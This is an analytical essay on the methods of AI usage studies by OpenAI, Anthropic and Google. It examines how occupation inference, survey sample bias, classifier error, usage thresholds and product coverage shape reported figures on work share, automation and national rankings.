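Some of this crossover may come from how the study divides occupations, since Chin and Richmond acknowledge that the boundaries are not always precise. The study counts 75% of designers' occupation-specific messages as other occupations' work, including the 28–29% that most closely match marketing tasks. Among designers, the most typical of these tasks include creating marketing materials, but a graphic designer who makes a flyer for a sales campaign is doing ordinary design work. If all the marketing tasks counted as design, the 75% could fall as low as 46%.

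The results also depend on how the study handles activities shared by several occupations. Chin and Richmond say that crossover makes up between 11% and 30% of messages in every group, but elsewhere they report 35.2% for designers. The higher figure comes from an analysis that assigns each activity to a single occupation, so an activity that belongs to both design and marketing can count as marketing even when a designer does it. The researchers also reclassified some activities by hand, for example by treating all editing as generic.

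But the boundaries between occupations would have to be very wrong to explain all the cross-occupation messages. Even if half of those messages were really part of the sender's own job, 22% of occupation-specific messages (8.4 out of 38.6) would still concern someone else's job.

Badly drawn boundaries between occupations in O*NET would produce crossover even if nobody's job had changed, which would weaken OpenAI's suggestion that AI is broadening people's jobs. But the problem of inferring jobs from tasks remains either way. A study that uses O*NET to interpret logs will attribute a designer's flyers to marketing, whether O*NET wrongly leaves flyers out of design or the designer has taken over a marketer's work.

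Some evidence suggests that part of the crossover is real. Among users with a typical number of messages, the cross-occupation share was 18.9% in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than 100. Errors in O*NET should affect large and small firms about equally, whereas people in small firms have fewer specialists to ask. But this comparison doesn't adjust for occupation, so small workspaces may simply have more designers. Among the heaviest users, the share showed no steady trend with workspace size.

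OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), a follow-up from September, found that some tasks from outside people's usual occupations become a regular part of how they use AI. This would happen if jobs were broadening, but also if O*NET had missed a regular part of the job, so the finding doesn't establish which explanation is right.

Relying on data from individual accounts could also inflate crossover. A marketer with a ChatGPT Business account may write campaigns there and use a personal account for a side business or for help with the company's website. The personal account would then contain an unusually large share of non-marketing work.

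People also tend to need more help with unfamiliar work. An accountant might do a hundred calculations without AI and then ask ChatGPT how to fix a web page. All the accountant's messages would be cross-occupation, even though the accountant spent nearly all their working time on accounting. Chin and Richmond measure messages, not hours, and note that their data don't show how the same people would have divided their work without AI.

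### Who answered Anthropic's survey

Anthropic launched the Economic Index Survey in April 2026, inviting a random sample of Claude users, and linked their answers to their sessions from mid-May to early June. It left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in that period, since that was too few sessions to show much about their habits. About 9,700 people remained, and Anthropic classified up to 20 randomly chosen sessions for each.

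To be one of them, a person had to use Claude, use it often enough and answer the survey. Each stage may favour some groups, and the effects multiply. For women and men, the calculation is:

ratio of women to men in the sample = ratio in the population × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Here r₁ is women's likelihood of using Claude divided by men's, r₂ is the same ratio for using it often among Claude users, and r₃ is the same ratio for answering among frequent users. Women were 12% of the sample, or about 0.14 women for every man, so in a population with equal numbers of women and men, the three factors must multiply to about 0.14.

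Women could make up 12% of the sample for many reasons. If they were about half as likely as men to pass each stage, they would be 34% of Claude's users. If women and men were equally likely to pass each stage, women would be 12% of users. The 12% therefore can't be quoted as the share of women among Claude users.

Computing workers made up 30% of respondents but only 4% of US workers, so they would have to be about ten times as likely as everyone else to pass all three stages. Managers made up 23% of respondents and 7% of US workers, so they would have to be about four times as likely.

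Anthropic could estimate some of these effects from its own records. It could check whether people who ignored the invitation, or who had fewer than five sessions, used Claude for different things from those who answered. But it would need a survey of the wider population to find out how Claude users differ from everyone else.

Managers provide another test of inferring users' jobs from their tasks. They made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions. If managers are also 23% of users and use Claude as often as other people do, management tasks could make up at most 17% of their sessions (4 divided by 23), and only if managers did all of those tasks. Anthropic concludes that managers mostly use Claude for other things.

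That seems likely, even if managers were more willing to answer the survey. If they were only 12% of users, the maximum would rise to 33%, which still leaves two thirds of their sessions for other work. Some of this work is programming, since managers were among those producing code in Anthropic's Claude Code study. Many survey respondents also named management as something AI can't do.

Computing accounts for about 30% of respondents and a similar share of use. Inferring people's occupations from the log could still misclassify many of them, because managers sometimes write scripts and programmers sometimes plan holidays. These errors may roughly cancel out in the total.

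### What the missing women do to the averages

The survey also shows how an unrepresentative sample can change measures of delegation. After controlling for occupation, Anthropic found that women's automation share (the share of sessions in which they handed over tasks) was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's. Women's share of sessions using Claude Code was also 6.3 points lower, and they spent more active time in chat.

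Reweighting can correct for this by changing how much each group counts so that the sample matches a known population. If women counted for 50% of the sample instead of 12%, the average automation share would fall by about 2.8 points (0.38 × 7.3) and the Claude Code share by about 2.4 points.

Reweighting assumes that the women who answered resemble the women who are missing. That's doubtful here, because every woman in the sample used Claude at least five times in a few weeks. If women who use it less often, or not at all, would delegate differently, giving more weight to the frequent users won't reveal it. Similarly, counting each nurse in the sample ten times doesn't make those nurses typical of their occupation.

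### Delegation and optimism

Anthropic also asked how people expected AI to affect their work over the next year. People with a higher automation share thought AI could do more of their tasks, but they were also more likely to expect a positive effect on their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, and the meaning, autonomy and human contact in their work. The differences were largest for pay and finding a new job.

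The link between delegating to AI and feeling more confident about one's career may arise because enthusiasts are more willing to hand over whole tasks. Anthropic says it can't entirely rule this out. Its estimates changed little when it controlled for how long people had been using Claude.ai, which it treats as a rough measure of enthusiasm. This is some evidence against that explanation, but people can sign up early and lose interest, or join late and be enthusiastic.

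The pattern could also arise if some pessimistic heavy delegators are missing from the sample. Suppose half of heavy delegators and half of light delegators are optimistic. If half of the pessimistic heavy delegators then stop using Claude or ignore the survey, and everyone else remains, 67% of the heavy delegators in the sample will be optimistic, compared with 50% of the light delegators. This gap would appear even though delegation had not changed anyone's outlook.

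Random error is a less likely explanation. If a person hands over tasks half the time and only ten of their sessions are measured, their automation share has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. But such errors usually make a relationship look weaker, so the real link between delegation and optimism among these respondents may be stronger than the one Anthropic found.

Most respondents were positive about AI in general. About 86% said they worked faster, 68% said they were learning more and 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable. Heavier delegators were more likely than others to say their skills had gained value, and about as likely to say they were learning more. Anthropic cautions that people's skills can erode even while they report learning more.

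The same caution applies to fears about job loss. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, but the sample leans towards knowledge workers in stable employment. Someone who had already lost a job to AI might well have cancelled their subscription.

Respondents also said that AI could do more of their work than Anthropic's log-based measure suggested for their occupations. Anthropic says one possible reason is that the survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more. A translator who uses Claude every day may have a good idea of what it can do in their own work, but not of what it can do for translators who tried it and went back to working alone.

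### How much chatbot use is for work?

The share of conversations that are for work is one of the most widely quoted results from usage logs. Measuring it requires a classifier to infer the purpose of each message. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses a prompt that appears to follow OpenAI's. The classifier is told to label whether the last message seems related to "doing some work/employment", with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of something else. OpenAI's classifier had no information about users' jobs, so it would probably have counted a dermatologist's question about ice and pimples as personal.

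Non-work messages rose from 53% of consumer ChatGPT use in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues report that work messages also grew steadily, but non-work messages grew faster. Over the year, the number of work messages grew by a factor of 3.4 and the number of non-work messages by a factor of 8.

Non-work use grew mainly because existing users sent a larger share of personal messages, not because newcomers joined. More than two thirds of the growth came from within groups of people who had signed up at the same time. But the work share can also fall when work moves to products outside the data. Suppose consumer accounts produce 100 messages, 47 of them for work, and 20 of the work messages then move to business accounts bought by an employer. The consumer work share drops to 34% (27 out of 80), although people do as much work with ChatGPT as before.

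OpenAI says that leaving out business accounts probably understates work use. Coding tools have a similar effect, and OpenAI said in May 2026 that Codex, its coding tool, was probably drawing technical work away from chat. Work moving to business accounts and coding tools can explain some of the fall in the work share, but not the eightfold growth in personal messages.

In OpenAI's more recent Signals data, work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). This series samples messages differently from the one that gave 27% for June 2025, so the higher figure doesn't mean that work use has recovered.

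OpenAI explains that the original study drew conversations at random and then picked one message from each, whereas Signals samples from all messages, so long conversations count for more in Signals. If work conversations were 20% longer than others, a work share of 47% by the original method would become 51.6% by the Signals method. Signals also uses a smaller model to classify the messages. Because of these differences, trends are best measured within one series.

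Differences between platforms are larger still.

| Platform | Work share | Date of data | Unit | Products covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues | 27% | June 2025 | Message from a sampled conversation | Consumer plans |
| ChatGPT Signals, Rijo | 32.2% | Up to September 2026 | Message | Consumer plans |
| Claude, Appel and colleagues | 46% | November 2025 | Conversation | Claude.ai |
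| Google, Iscenko and colleagues | 14% | April 2026 | Interaction | Gemini app, AI Mode in Search, unpaid API |

The different dates alone make these figures hard to compare, because ChatGPT's work share fell by 20 points in a single year. The categories also differ. Anthropic's classifier sorts conversations into work, personal use and coursework, while OpenAI's labels messages only as work or not work. Many requests could fit more than one category. Among Claude conversations that produced a plan or strategy, Anthropic classified 44% as work and 49% as personal, and translations were also split almost evenly.

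Still, classification errors probably don't explain the whole gap between ChatGPT and Claude. For ChatGPT's true work share to be 46%, the classifier would have had to miss about 41% of work messages without ever mistaking a personal message for work. A separate study, *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), sorted ChatGPT conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Its classifier agreed closely with human labels on 194 conversations (kappa = 0.82). Although this was a different classifier, the result suggests that a language model can usually recognise work when it sees a whole conversation.

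Much of the gap therefore probably comes from who uses each product and what they use it for. A researcher with only Claude's data would estimate that nearly half of chatbot use is for work, while one with only Google's would estimate about one seventh.

Chatterji and colleagues expect their data to represent the average chatbot user better than earlier studies did, because ChatGPT has far more users than the platforms in those studies. This is reasonable, since a platform with a larger share of all users leaves fewer of them out, but the users it leaves out can still change the results. If ChatGPT accounted for 70% of all chatbot messages and 46% of the remaining messages were for work, the overall work share would be 33%. If only 14% of the remaining messages were for work, the overall share would be 23%.

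## Google's ATLAS study of occupations

Google's AI products should reach a wider range of people than most, since AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, has over a billion monthly users and the Gemini app has over 900 million. In July 2026, Google published the first version of ATLAS (the Activity, Task, Landscape, and Adoption Study), which covers 14.65 million interactions with the Gemini app, AI Mode and the Gemini API from 6 to 19 April. Iscenko and colleagues conclude that AI use at work is broad but shallow, and that people seldom use it to automate whole tasks. Their measures of breadth, depth and automation depend heavily on the cutoffs they chose.

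### From conversations to clusters

Google sampled about five million interactions from each product and weighted them so that larger products counted for more. A classifier separated work from other uses. Work meant tasks done in the course of a job, which excludes studying and job hunting. Gemini then summarised each work conversation in a sentence or two and listed the specialised knowledge and tools involved.

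A Google DeepMind tool called OCTO then clustered the summaries. It converts each summary into a list of numbers, links it to others with similar numbers, and merges the closest ones into groups. This produced 550,407 clusters covering both work and non-work use, averaging about 27 interactions each. Gemini wrote a description of every cluster, and a classifier matched that description first to one of 34 broad groups of occupations, then to an occupation, then to one of that occupation's O*NET tasks. The classifier received the options in random order because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

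Google would group the school secretary's printer conversation with others about printers that had lost their connection, and the classifier would probably assign the whole cluster to computer support. Because the classifier chooses an occupation before a task, Google doesn't have to split a task's count among the occupations that share it, as Anthropic did.

Clustering can also keep a rare task out of the results. If 27 people ask about the same task but OCTO sorts them into three clusters of nine, each cluster falls below Google's minimum of 10 users, so none is reported.

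### Three checks on the labels

Google's privacy rules kept researchers from reading the conversations, so for the first check they had Gemini invent 16,050 work requests, each based on a known occupation and task, and 2,751 non-work requests. Some were short fragments, and others had typos or messy attachments. The researchers ran them through the pipeline and counted how often a cluster's label matched the most common true label among its requests.

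In the second check, three Google annotators chose occupational groups for 120 real cluster descriptions without seeing the classifier's choice. In the third, the annotators saw new descriptions with their assigned labels and judged whether each label fitted, or was close enough not to distort the economic interpretation.

| Level | Correct on invented requests | Matched at least two of three annotators | Annotators found the label reasonable |
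|---|---|---|---|
| Broad occupational group | 71.6% | 85% | 96.1% |
| Occupation | 42.5% | – | 92.8% |
| Task | 22.6% | – | 85.8% |

At the level of tasks, the first and third checks differ by 63 percentage points. Part of the gap exists because O*NET tasks overlap, so a label can be reasonable without being the one Gemini started from. The third check is also much easier to pass, since people often accept a label they wouldn't have chosen. The annotators saw only descriptions of clusters, so they couldn't notice if a description was wrong or if a cluster mixed unrelated requests. The invented requests do test the clustering and the descriptions, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both wrote and classified them, which may have made the test too easy.

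People don't classify occupations very consistently either. Iscenko and colleagues cite Nancy Mathiowetz's 1992 finding that workers and their employers disagreed about the worker's occupation 24% of the time in broad categories and 48% in detailed ones. The results for broad groups therefore seem good enough to use, but those for single tasks should be treated with a lot of caution.

The work classifier was correct for 93.7% of the invented requests, in a test with equal numbers of work and non-work. This sounds reassuring, but real conversations are mostly personal, and only about 14% of those in the Gemini app and AI Mode received the work label. If the classifier were wrong 6.3% of the time in both directions, the true work share would be about 8.8%:

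(0.14 + 0.937 − 1) / (0.937 + 0.937 − 1) = 0.088

Personal conversations would then make up about 40% of the conversations labelled as work. Google doesn't publish separate error rates for personal conversations labelled as work and work conversations labelled as personal, so the real proportion could be much lower or somewhat higher.

Mistaking personal use for work matters most for manual jobs. More than ten thousand interactions in the work data matched car mechanics' tasks, such as testing components and rewiring systems. Iscenko and colleagues treat these as evidence that people in manual trades use AI on the job. But repairing one's own vehicle is also among the most over-represented activities in Google's non-work data, compared with the time Americans spend on it. A car owner who describes a wiring fault in technical terms could easily be classified as a mechanic.

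### What 68% and 88% mean

Google counts an occupation as having AI use if at least 50 users worldwide got help with its tasks during the two weeks. By this standard, 68% of 761 occupations had some use, and these occupations account for 88.4% of US civilian employment. *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026), the company's announcement, rounds the employment share to 90%.

The 88% includes every American worker in an occupation once 50 people anywhere in the world have asked Gemini for help with that occupation's tasks. If 50 people ask for help with cashiers' tasks, every cashier in the United States is counted, even if none of the 50 is American or a cashier. The figure is therefore not the share of American workers who use AI. In principle, about 26,000 users worldwide (50 for each of some 517 occupations) would be enough to produce both headline figures. The real number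 of users is certainly far higher, but it can't be calculated from the 88%.

A US Census Bureau survey gives some idea of the difference. According to the technology news site TechInformed, 18% of firms said they had used AI in a business function in the previous two weeks, or 32% when weighted by employment. The survey covered November 2025 to January 2026, a few months before Google's sample. It could miss employees who use chatbots without telling anyone, but could count firms where only a few people use AI.

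Iscenko and colleagues similarly treat a share of conversations as a share of people. They estimate that work use represents between 135 million and 260 million monthly users by multiplying the number of users by the work share of conversations. If one in seven of each user's conversations were about work, the work share would be 14%, but all of the users would be using AI for work.

### Twenty-five users per task

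For the depth figure, a task counts as used if at least 25 users worldwide attempted it with Gemini. About 20% of all O*NET tasks met this threshold, but 29% of occupations had no tasks that did. Google excludes those occupations and reports that the median occupation among the rest had use in 21% of its tasks. Including them would lower the median.

Axios' *Google* (2026) described this as "the average worker using it for only 21% of tasks", but the figure doesn't measure individual workers' use. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, and 100 people in it use Gemini for one task each, split evenly across four tasks. Google would report use in 20% of the occupation's tasks, even though each person used it for only 5%.

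The median also counts all occupations equally, whatever their size, which makes AI use look a good deal shallower than it does when large occupations count for more. The roughly 30% of occupations with AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks employ between 44% and 50% of US workers. (This is a range because the employment data use broader categories than O*NET.) The 11% of occupations with AI use in at least half of their tasks employ 26–31% of workers.

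Both thresholds are fixed numbers of users, so the results depend on the size of the sample. The invented example below has three occupations with five tasks each, and nobody uses AI for more than one task. Doubling the sample doubles the number of users for every task.

| Occupation | Users per task | Tasks with 25 or more | Users per task, double sample | Tasks with 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
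| Bookkeepers | 200, 40, 20, 15, 3 | 2 of 5 | 400, 80, 40, 30, 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Florists | 30, 16, 14, 4, 1 | 1 of 5 | 60, 32, 28, 8, 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Roofers | 14, 7, 4, 1, 0 | 0 of 5 | 28, 14, 8, 2, 0 | 1 of 5 |

The roofers have only 26 users in the original sample, so only the other two occupations reach the threshold of 50. The median share of tasks among occupations with any counted task is 30%, halfway between 40% and 20%. In the double sample, all three occupations qualify and the median is 60%. Keeping the original sample but lowering the thresholds to 25 users per occupation and 13 per task would also raise the median to 60%, and in both cases people use AI just as they did before.

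A larger sample can also lower the median. If there were eight occupations like roofers instead of one, doubling the sample would add eight occupations with one counted task each, and the median would fall from 30% to 20%. A future edition of ATLAS could therefore report shallower use simply because Google had detected more occupations.

The thresholds help explain why Google's figures are lower than Anthropic's despite a much larger sample. Google found use in at least a quarter of tasks for 30% of occupations, while Handa and colleagues found 36% and Anthropic found 49% when it combined its samples. Anthropic's minimum was 15 conversations from five accounts, whereas Google required 25 users after discarding its smallest clusters. Iscenko and colleagues say that the figures are not entirely comparable.

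They also argue that classification errors affect a task's exact count more than whether it appears at all. This is true of common tasks, which would pass the threshold anyway. But one or two mislabelled clusters of average size could be enough to bring a rare task up to 25 users, so errors in popular areas of work may make neighbouring tasks look used when they aren't.

### Google's definition of automation

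To find out what people wanted from the AI, Google sorted its work clusters into five categories of intent:

| Category | What the user wants from the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task automation | To carry out the core task, or a major part of it, from start to finish | Translating a whole report (invented) |
| Partial drafting and generation | To produce a substantial piece that still needs editing, data or other work | Verifying certain transactions for a tax return |
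| Review and refinement | To edit or check something a person made | Checking a translation for consistency |
| Ideation and strategy | To help think something through | Discussing how several sources apply to a business problem |
| Information retrieval and learning | To give facts or explain how to do something | Explaining how to test a car part (invented) |

The best-known result is that fewer than 10% of conversations in non-routine cognitive work were aimed at automation, compared with more than a quarter in routine cognitive work, which follows rules. Non-routine cognitive work requires judgement, problem-solving or creativity and can't be reduced to rules. It accounts for about 35% of O*NET tasks but 65% of work interactions with Gemini.

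The 10% therefore applies only to non-routine cognitive work, which made up 65% of work interactions. Cognitive work of both kinds made up 86%, so the routine kind accounted for about 21%. If the automation rates were roughly 10% for non-routine and 25% for routine cognitive work, automation in cognitive work would come to about 12% of all work interactions (0.65 × 10% + 0.21 × 25%). Manual and interpersonal work would add little, because automation was rarer there.

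Clustering may also hide some automation. Google labels the intent of a whole cluster, but it forms clusters from summaries of the task and the tools involved, so people with different intentions can end up in the same cluster. If 30% of the users in every cluster wanted the AI to do the whole job and 70% wanted a draft, a classifier that chose the most common intent would report no automation. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster can contain several intents, and call the classifier a preliminary attempt. They could estimate the size of this problem by classifying a sample of individual summaries before clustering.

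### Why Claude appears more automated

In November 2025, Anthropic classified 45% of Claude.ai conversations as automation, compared with roughly 12% for Gemini. Some of this gap arises because the two companies define automation differently. Anthropic's label depends mostly on how the user and Claude interact, while Google's depends on how much of an O*NET task the user wants the AI to complete.

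If a lawyer asks for the first draft of a contract in one message and then leaves, Anthropic would probably count the conversation as automation, since there was almost no back-and-forth. Google would probably call it partial drafting, because the lawyer still has to finish the contract. Conversely, if an analyst spends 20 messages working with the AI until it has produced a complete report, Anthropic might count the conversation as augmentation and Google might count it as automation.

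Google's definition also depends on which task the classifier chooses. Checking transactions is only part of preparing a tax return, but it could be the whole of a narrower task in another occupation. Since the classifier often confuses similar tasks, it may misjudge how much of the task the user handed over.

Results also depend on which product is measured. Using the same definition of automation, Appel and colleagues found 77% automation in Anthropic's API in August 2025, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. TechInformed gives 75% for the API in the November data. Anthropic found a similar difference between Claude Code and chat. Google reports intent for its three products together, and one of them is part of a search engine, where many people arrive with a question. This would tend to increase information retrieval even if the same people delegated freely in other products.

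Finally, the users differ. Programmers, who are over-represented in Anthropic's user survey, have more opportunities than most people to hand over a whole task and test the result. But the published figures can't show how much of the gap is due to users. To estimate that, Google would first have to apply Anthropic's definition to its own conversations, which would show how much the definition contributes. Comparing only chat with chat, and then only similar tasks, would remove much of the effect of surface and type of work. The remaining gap would be a better estimate of how differently the two groups of users behave.

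### The wage gradient

Google also divided the number of US conversations matched to each occupation by the number of people employed in it. Occupations with 1% higher median earnings had 2.68% more conversations per worker. At that rate, an occupation with twice the pay of another would have about 6.4 times as many conversations per worker. When Google also accounted for the share of workers with a degree, the 2.68% fell to 1.86%, so twice the pay would mean about 3.6 times as many. Earnings and education together explained only about a third of the variation between occupations.

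The average of occupations' median salaries is $82,919 when weighted by Gemini conversations and $62,252 when weighted by employment. Iscenko and colleagues call the lower figure the national median, but it is an average of medians, and it leaves out occupations where Google saw no use. Many of those occupations are low-paid, such as fast food cooks, so including them would probably widen the gap.

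The gap shows that the sample leans strongly towards the work of well-paid occupations. An average across all work conversations, including the share that aims at automation, therefore reflects the tasks of financial analysts and software developers much more than those of home health aides. The $82,919 figure is based on the salaries of the occupations that the classifier chose, not on what Gemini's users earn. If a receptionist on $38,000 asks for help with a sales forecast, the conversation may count at a market analyst's salary. The two weeks also included the US tax deadline of 15 April, which may have increased the apparent use by accountants and other financial occupations.

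Google also scored the expertise of each task by how rare and specialised the words in its O*NET description are. Among cognitive tasks, those in the lowest quarter for expertise were the most over-represented in the logs, which makes it harder to say that experts use AI most. Writing product specifications was a common example. This could be because well-paid professionals use AI for the simpler parts of their jobs, or because people in other jobs use it to do simple versions of professionals' work, and the logs don't show which.

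### The missing business products

Iscenko and colleagues say they found no evidence in ATLAS for predictions of imminent mass automation and job losses among white-collar workers. But the data exclude many of the products where such automation would be easiest to find, including Google Workspace (the company's office software), Gemini Enterprise and Antigravity (Google's tool for coding with AI agents). They also lack the content of paid API requests, including those from businesses using Google Cloud, and of all API requests from the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

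Scott Strand, one of the study's lead researchers, told Axios that Google would love to use the data from its business products but that "it just wasn't even an option for us", because the company doesn't keep the logs. That is a good reason for the omission, but the sample is still less representative without this data, because a company that wants to process thousands of invoices without human involvement is much more likely to pay for an API than to have an employee paste them into the Gemini app.

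Including the missing products could change the overall automation share substantially. If they accounted for 30% of all work use and half of that use were automation, the share would rise from roughly 12% to about 23% (0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 50%). Workspace alone might not raise it, since help with a paragraph in a document is often drafting or editing. Paid API requests and coding agents are more likely to raise it, judging by the results for Claude.

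Google may have missed some delegation even within the products it studied. Its chat records exclude attached files, and it dropped requests shorter than 10 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Someone who uploads a report and types "Translate this into French" delegates a whole task in four words. If Google counted only the typed text, it would have dropped that request.

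## Comparing countries and US states

Anthropic and Google also use their logs to compare how much people in different countries use AI, and Anthropic compares US states the same way. These rankings raise the representativeness problem on a larger scale, because each uses one company's users to represent all AI users in a country. Researchers can now check the rankings against official surveys, which often put countries in a different order.

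### The Anthropic AI Usage Index

Appel and colleagues introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index in the September 2025 edition of the Economic Index. It compares a place's share of Claude conversations with its share of people aged 15 to 64:

index = share of Claude use / share of working-age population

An index of 1 means that a place's share of Claude use equals its share of the working-age population. Anthropic gives Denmark an index of 2.1 for November 2025. Denmark's share of the working-age population in the calculation, worked out from the August figures, is about 0.103%, so it must have produced about 0.217% of the conversations (0.217 / 0.103 = 2.1), or roughly 2,200 in a sample of a million.

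The same arithmetic gives the United States 6% of the working-age population (21.6% of use divided by an index of 3.62). Its share of the world's working-age population is closer to 4%, so the calculation probably leaves out countries where Claude isn't available, such as China.

The index is relative, so a country's index can fall while its use grows. Denmark's fell from 2.31 in August to 2.1 in November. Growth in Claude use of 30% worldwide and 18% in Denmark over those three months would have produced that drop.

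### Three reasons for a high index

A country's Claude use per person depends on how many people use AI, how many of those choose Claude, and how much each of them uses it:

conversations per person = (AI users / people) × (Claude users / AI users) × (conversations / Claude users)

The index combines all three. In this invented example, each Claude user has ten conversations a month.

| Per 1,000 working-age people | Country A | Country B | Country C |
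|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| Share of AI users who use Claude | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude users | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| Claude conversations a month | 400 | 80 | 120 |

Countries A and B have the same AI adoption and intensity of use, yet A's index is five times B's. Country C has the highest adoption of the three, but its index is less than a third of A's.

Differences of this kind must exist in the real data. In August 2025, Israel had the highest index, 7.00, about three times Denmark's. *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), from the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, reports a survey in which 48% of people in Denmark had used generative AI in the previous three months. If adoption alone explained the gap, about 145% of Israelis would have to use AI. Israeli AI users must therefore be more likely than Danish ones to choose Claude, or use Claude more, or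 both.

### Other distortions in national figures

Anthropic works out where a conversation took place from the user's IP address. It excludes conversations that come through hosting services or VPNs, which hide a user's location. This prevents some errors, but it also makes usage look lower than it is in countries where many people or employers rely on VPNs. API usage is harder to locate. As Iscenko and colleagues point out, if a chatbot for people in Mexico runs on a server in the United States, its requests count as American.

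Anthropic's country figures cover only the Free, Pro and Max plans. If Danish companies buy business accounts for their staff and Polish companies don't, the figures will leave out work use in Denmark but include it in Poland.

Price also matters, since a subscription that costs the same everywhere takes a much larger share of income in Nigeria than in Norway. But price can't fully explain low use in poor countries, because Google found a similar link between income and use when it counted only free services.

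Language can affect who uses a product and how much use the logs record. People who speak only an unsupported language may not appear in the logs at all. In countries where English is not the main language, Google found that English conversations had 9–12% more turns and 18–20% more tokens than main-language conversations about similar activities. Counting messages instead of conversations would therefore make these countries look more active.

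Competing products can reverse a ranking of countries based on one product's logs. Iscenko and colleagues give the example of a country where only one AI product is available, while its neighbours have many to choose from. In that product's logs, the first country would look like the regional leader, even if its neighbours used more AI overall.

Small samples add random error. Anthropic's main comparisons include only countries with at least 200 conversations. With n conversations, the margin of error on the index is roughly 1.96/√n, or 14% at the minimum of 200. Malta had 283 conversations and an index of 2.83, so its true value could plausibly be between 2.5 and 3.2. That range covers 7th to 13th place in the August ranking. Automated abuse can distort the figures for small places more than chance does. Anthropic excluded the Seychelles from its November analysis because abusive traffic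 made up a large fraction of use there.

### Richer countries use more AI

Both companies find a strong link between use and national income. A country with 1% higher GDP per person has about 0.7% more Claude use per person and about 0.9% more use of Google's conversational AI. At these rates, a country with ten times another's GDP per person would have about five times as much Claude use per person (10^0.7) and about eight times as much use of Google's AI (10^0.9).

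The gradients for Claude and Google appear to use different measures of income, so they don't show that Claude's users are spread more evenly than Google's. Google adjusts GDP for local prices, while the chart by Appel and colleagues appears to use ordinary US dollars. Goods and services tend to be cheaper in poor countries, so the adjustment makes the income gap between countries smaller. Suppose one country is 25 times as rich as another in ordinary dollars but only 8 times as rich after the adjustment. With a gradient of 0.7, the richer country would have about 9.5 times as much Claude use. Measured against adjusted income, the same difference in use gives a gradient of about 1.1, which is steeper than Google's.

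Anthropic's minimum of 200 conversations per country probably also makes the gradient between income and usage look flatter than it is. If two equally poor countries of the same size had 300 and 100 conversations, only the first would stay in the analysis, and poor countries would appear to use Claude more than they do.

Both gradients describe differences between countries at a single point in time. A country whose economy grows by 10% won't necessarily use Claude 7% more, because education, internet access and types of work also differ between rich and poor countries. Google tested the role of internet access by dividing conversations by internet users instead of population. This nearly tripled Sub-Saharan Africa's figure relative to other regions but didn't close the gap.

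Use of Google's conversational AI differs greatly between countries. The fifth of countries with the highest use have 11% of the population in the data and 30% of the conversations. The lowest fifth have 17% of the population and 2% of the conversations, so the highest fifth have about 23 times as many conversations per person.

US states show a different pattern. In August 2025, a state with 1% higher GDP per person had 1.8% more Claude use per person, but income explained less than half of the variation between states. In the November data, the share of workers in computing and mathematical occupations accounted for nearly two thirds of the variation. Washington, D.C., Virginia and Washington State all have many such workers and high Claude use.

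### Google's adjustment for its own reach

Google tries to remove the effect of product choice from its country comparisons. StatCounter, a web analytics company, has tracking code on millions of websites and records which chatbot sent each visitor who arrived through a chatbot's link. Google uses Gemini's share of these visits as an estimate of its share of chatbot use in each country. In simplified form, the adjustment is:

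adjusted use = Google AI conversations per person / Gemini's share of visits from chatbots

This would work for Claude in the invented example. Country A's 400 conversations divided by 10% and country B's 80 divided by 2% both give 4,000, so the two countries correctly come out equal.

Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge two problems, one of which is that StatCounter covers the Gemini app but not AI Mode. Google has to assume that where the app is unpopular, AI Mode is unpopular to the same degree. Suppose a country has 20 app conversations and 80 AI Mode conversations per 1,000 people. A strong local rival has cut the app's share to half the world average, but AI Mode is as popular as anywhere else. Doubling only the app's conversations would give a total of 120, but Google's method doubles both and gives 200.

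The other problem is that StatCounter counts clicks rather than conversations. Suppose users of rival chatbots click on links twice as often as Gemini users. In a country where Gemini has half of all conversations, its share of clicks will be only 33%, and the adjustment will overstate AI use by a factor of 1.5. Where Gemini has 10% of conversations, its share of clicks will be about 5%, and the adjustment will overstate AI use by a factor of 1.9. The adjustment therefore inflates AI use more in countries where Gemini has a smaller share, even if each chatbot's users click equally often in every country.

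Even a perfect adjustment would estimate the number of AI conversations per person, not the share of people who use AI. Google also has no equivalent data for its API, so it leaves the API ranking unadjusted.

Still, adjusting for product choice is better than ignoring it. Google also publishes the unadjusted results, which show a strong link with income too, so the adjustment didn't create the link.

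### Students, programmers and national habits

People in poorer countries use Claude for coursework more than people in richer ones do, and Google found the same pattern for education. This may simply be because students are among the first people to use AI, and doesn't necessarily mean that people in these countries are especially enthusiastic about learning with it.

Suppose 60% of students' conversations and 5% of everyone else's are for coursework, in every country. In a country where few people use Claude, students account for half of all conversations, so the coursework share is 32.5%. In a country where use has spread to office workers, parents and retired people, students account for 15% of conversations, and the coursework share is about 13%, even though students in both countries use Claude for coursework at the same rate.

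Poorer countries also tend to have younger populations, and Anthropic suggests that coursework may be better suited to a free account than complex programming is. School calendars can also affect the figures. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations worldwide, which Anthropic attributes partly to winter holidays. If a country's students were on holiday during the sampled week, the data would understate how much they usually use AI for coursework.

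Anthropic found that work makes up a larger share of Claude use in richer countries, while Google found that it makes up a larger share of its conversational AI use in poorer ones, especially in Africa. Google suggests that people with expensive mobile data may save AI for useful tasks, but also that its figures may undercount work in rich countries because they exclude business accounts. A national habit of using AI for work should show up in both products, so the work share in one company's logs is not a reliable guide to a country's priorities.

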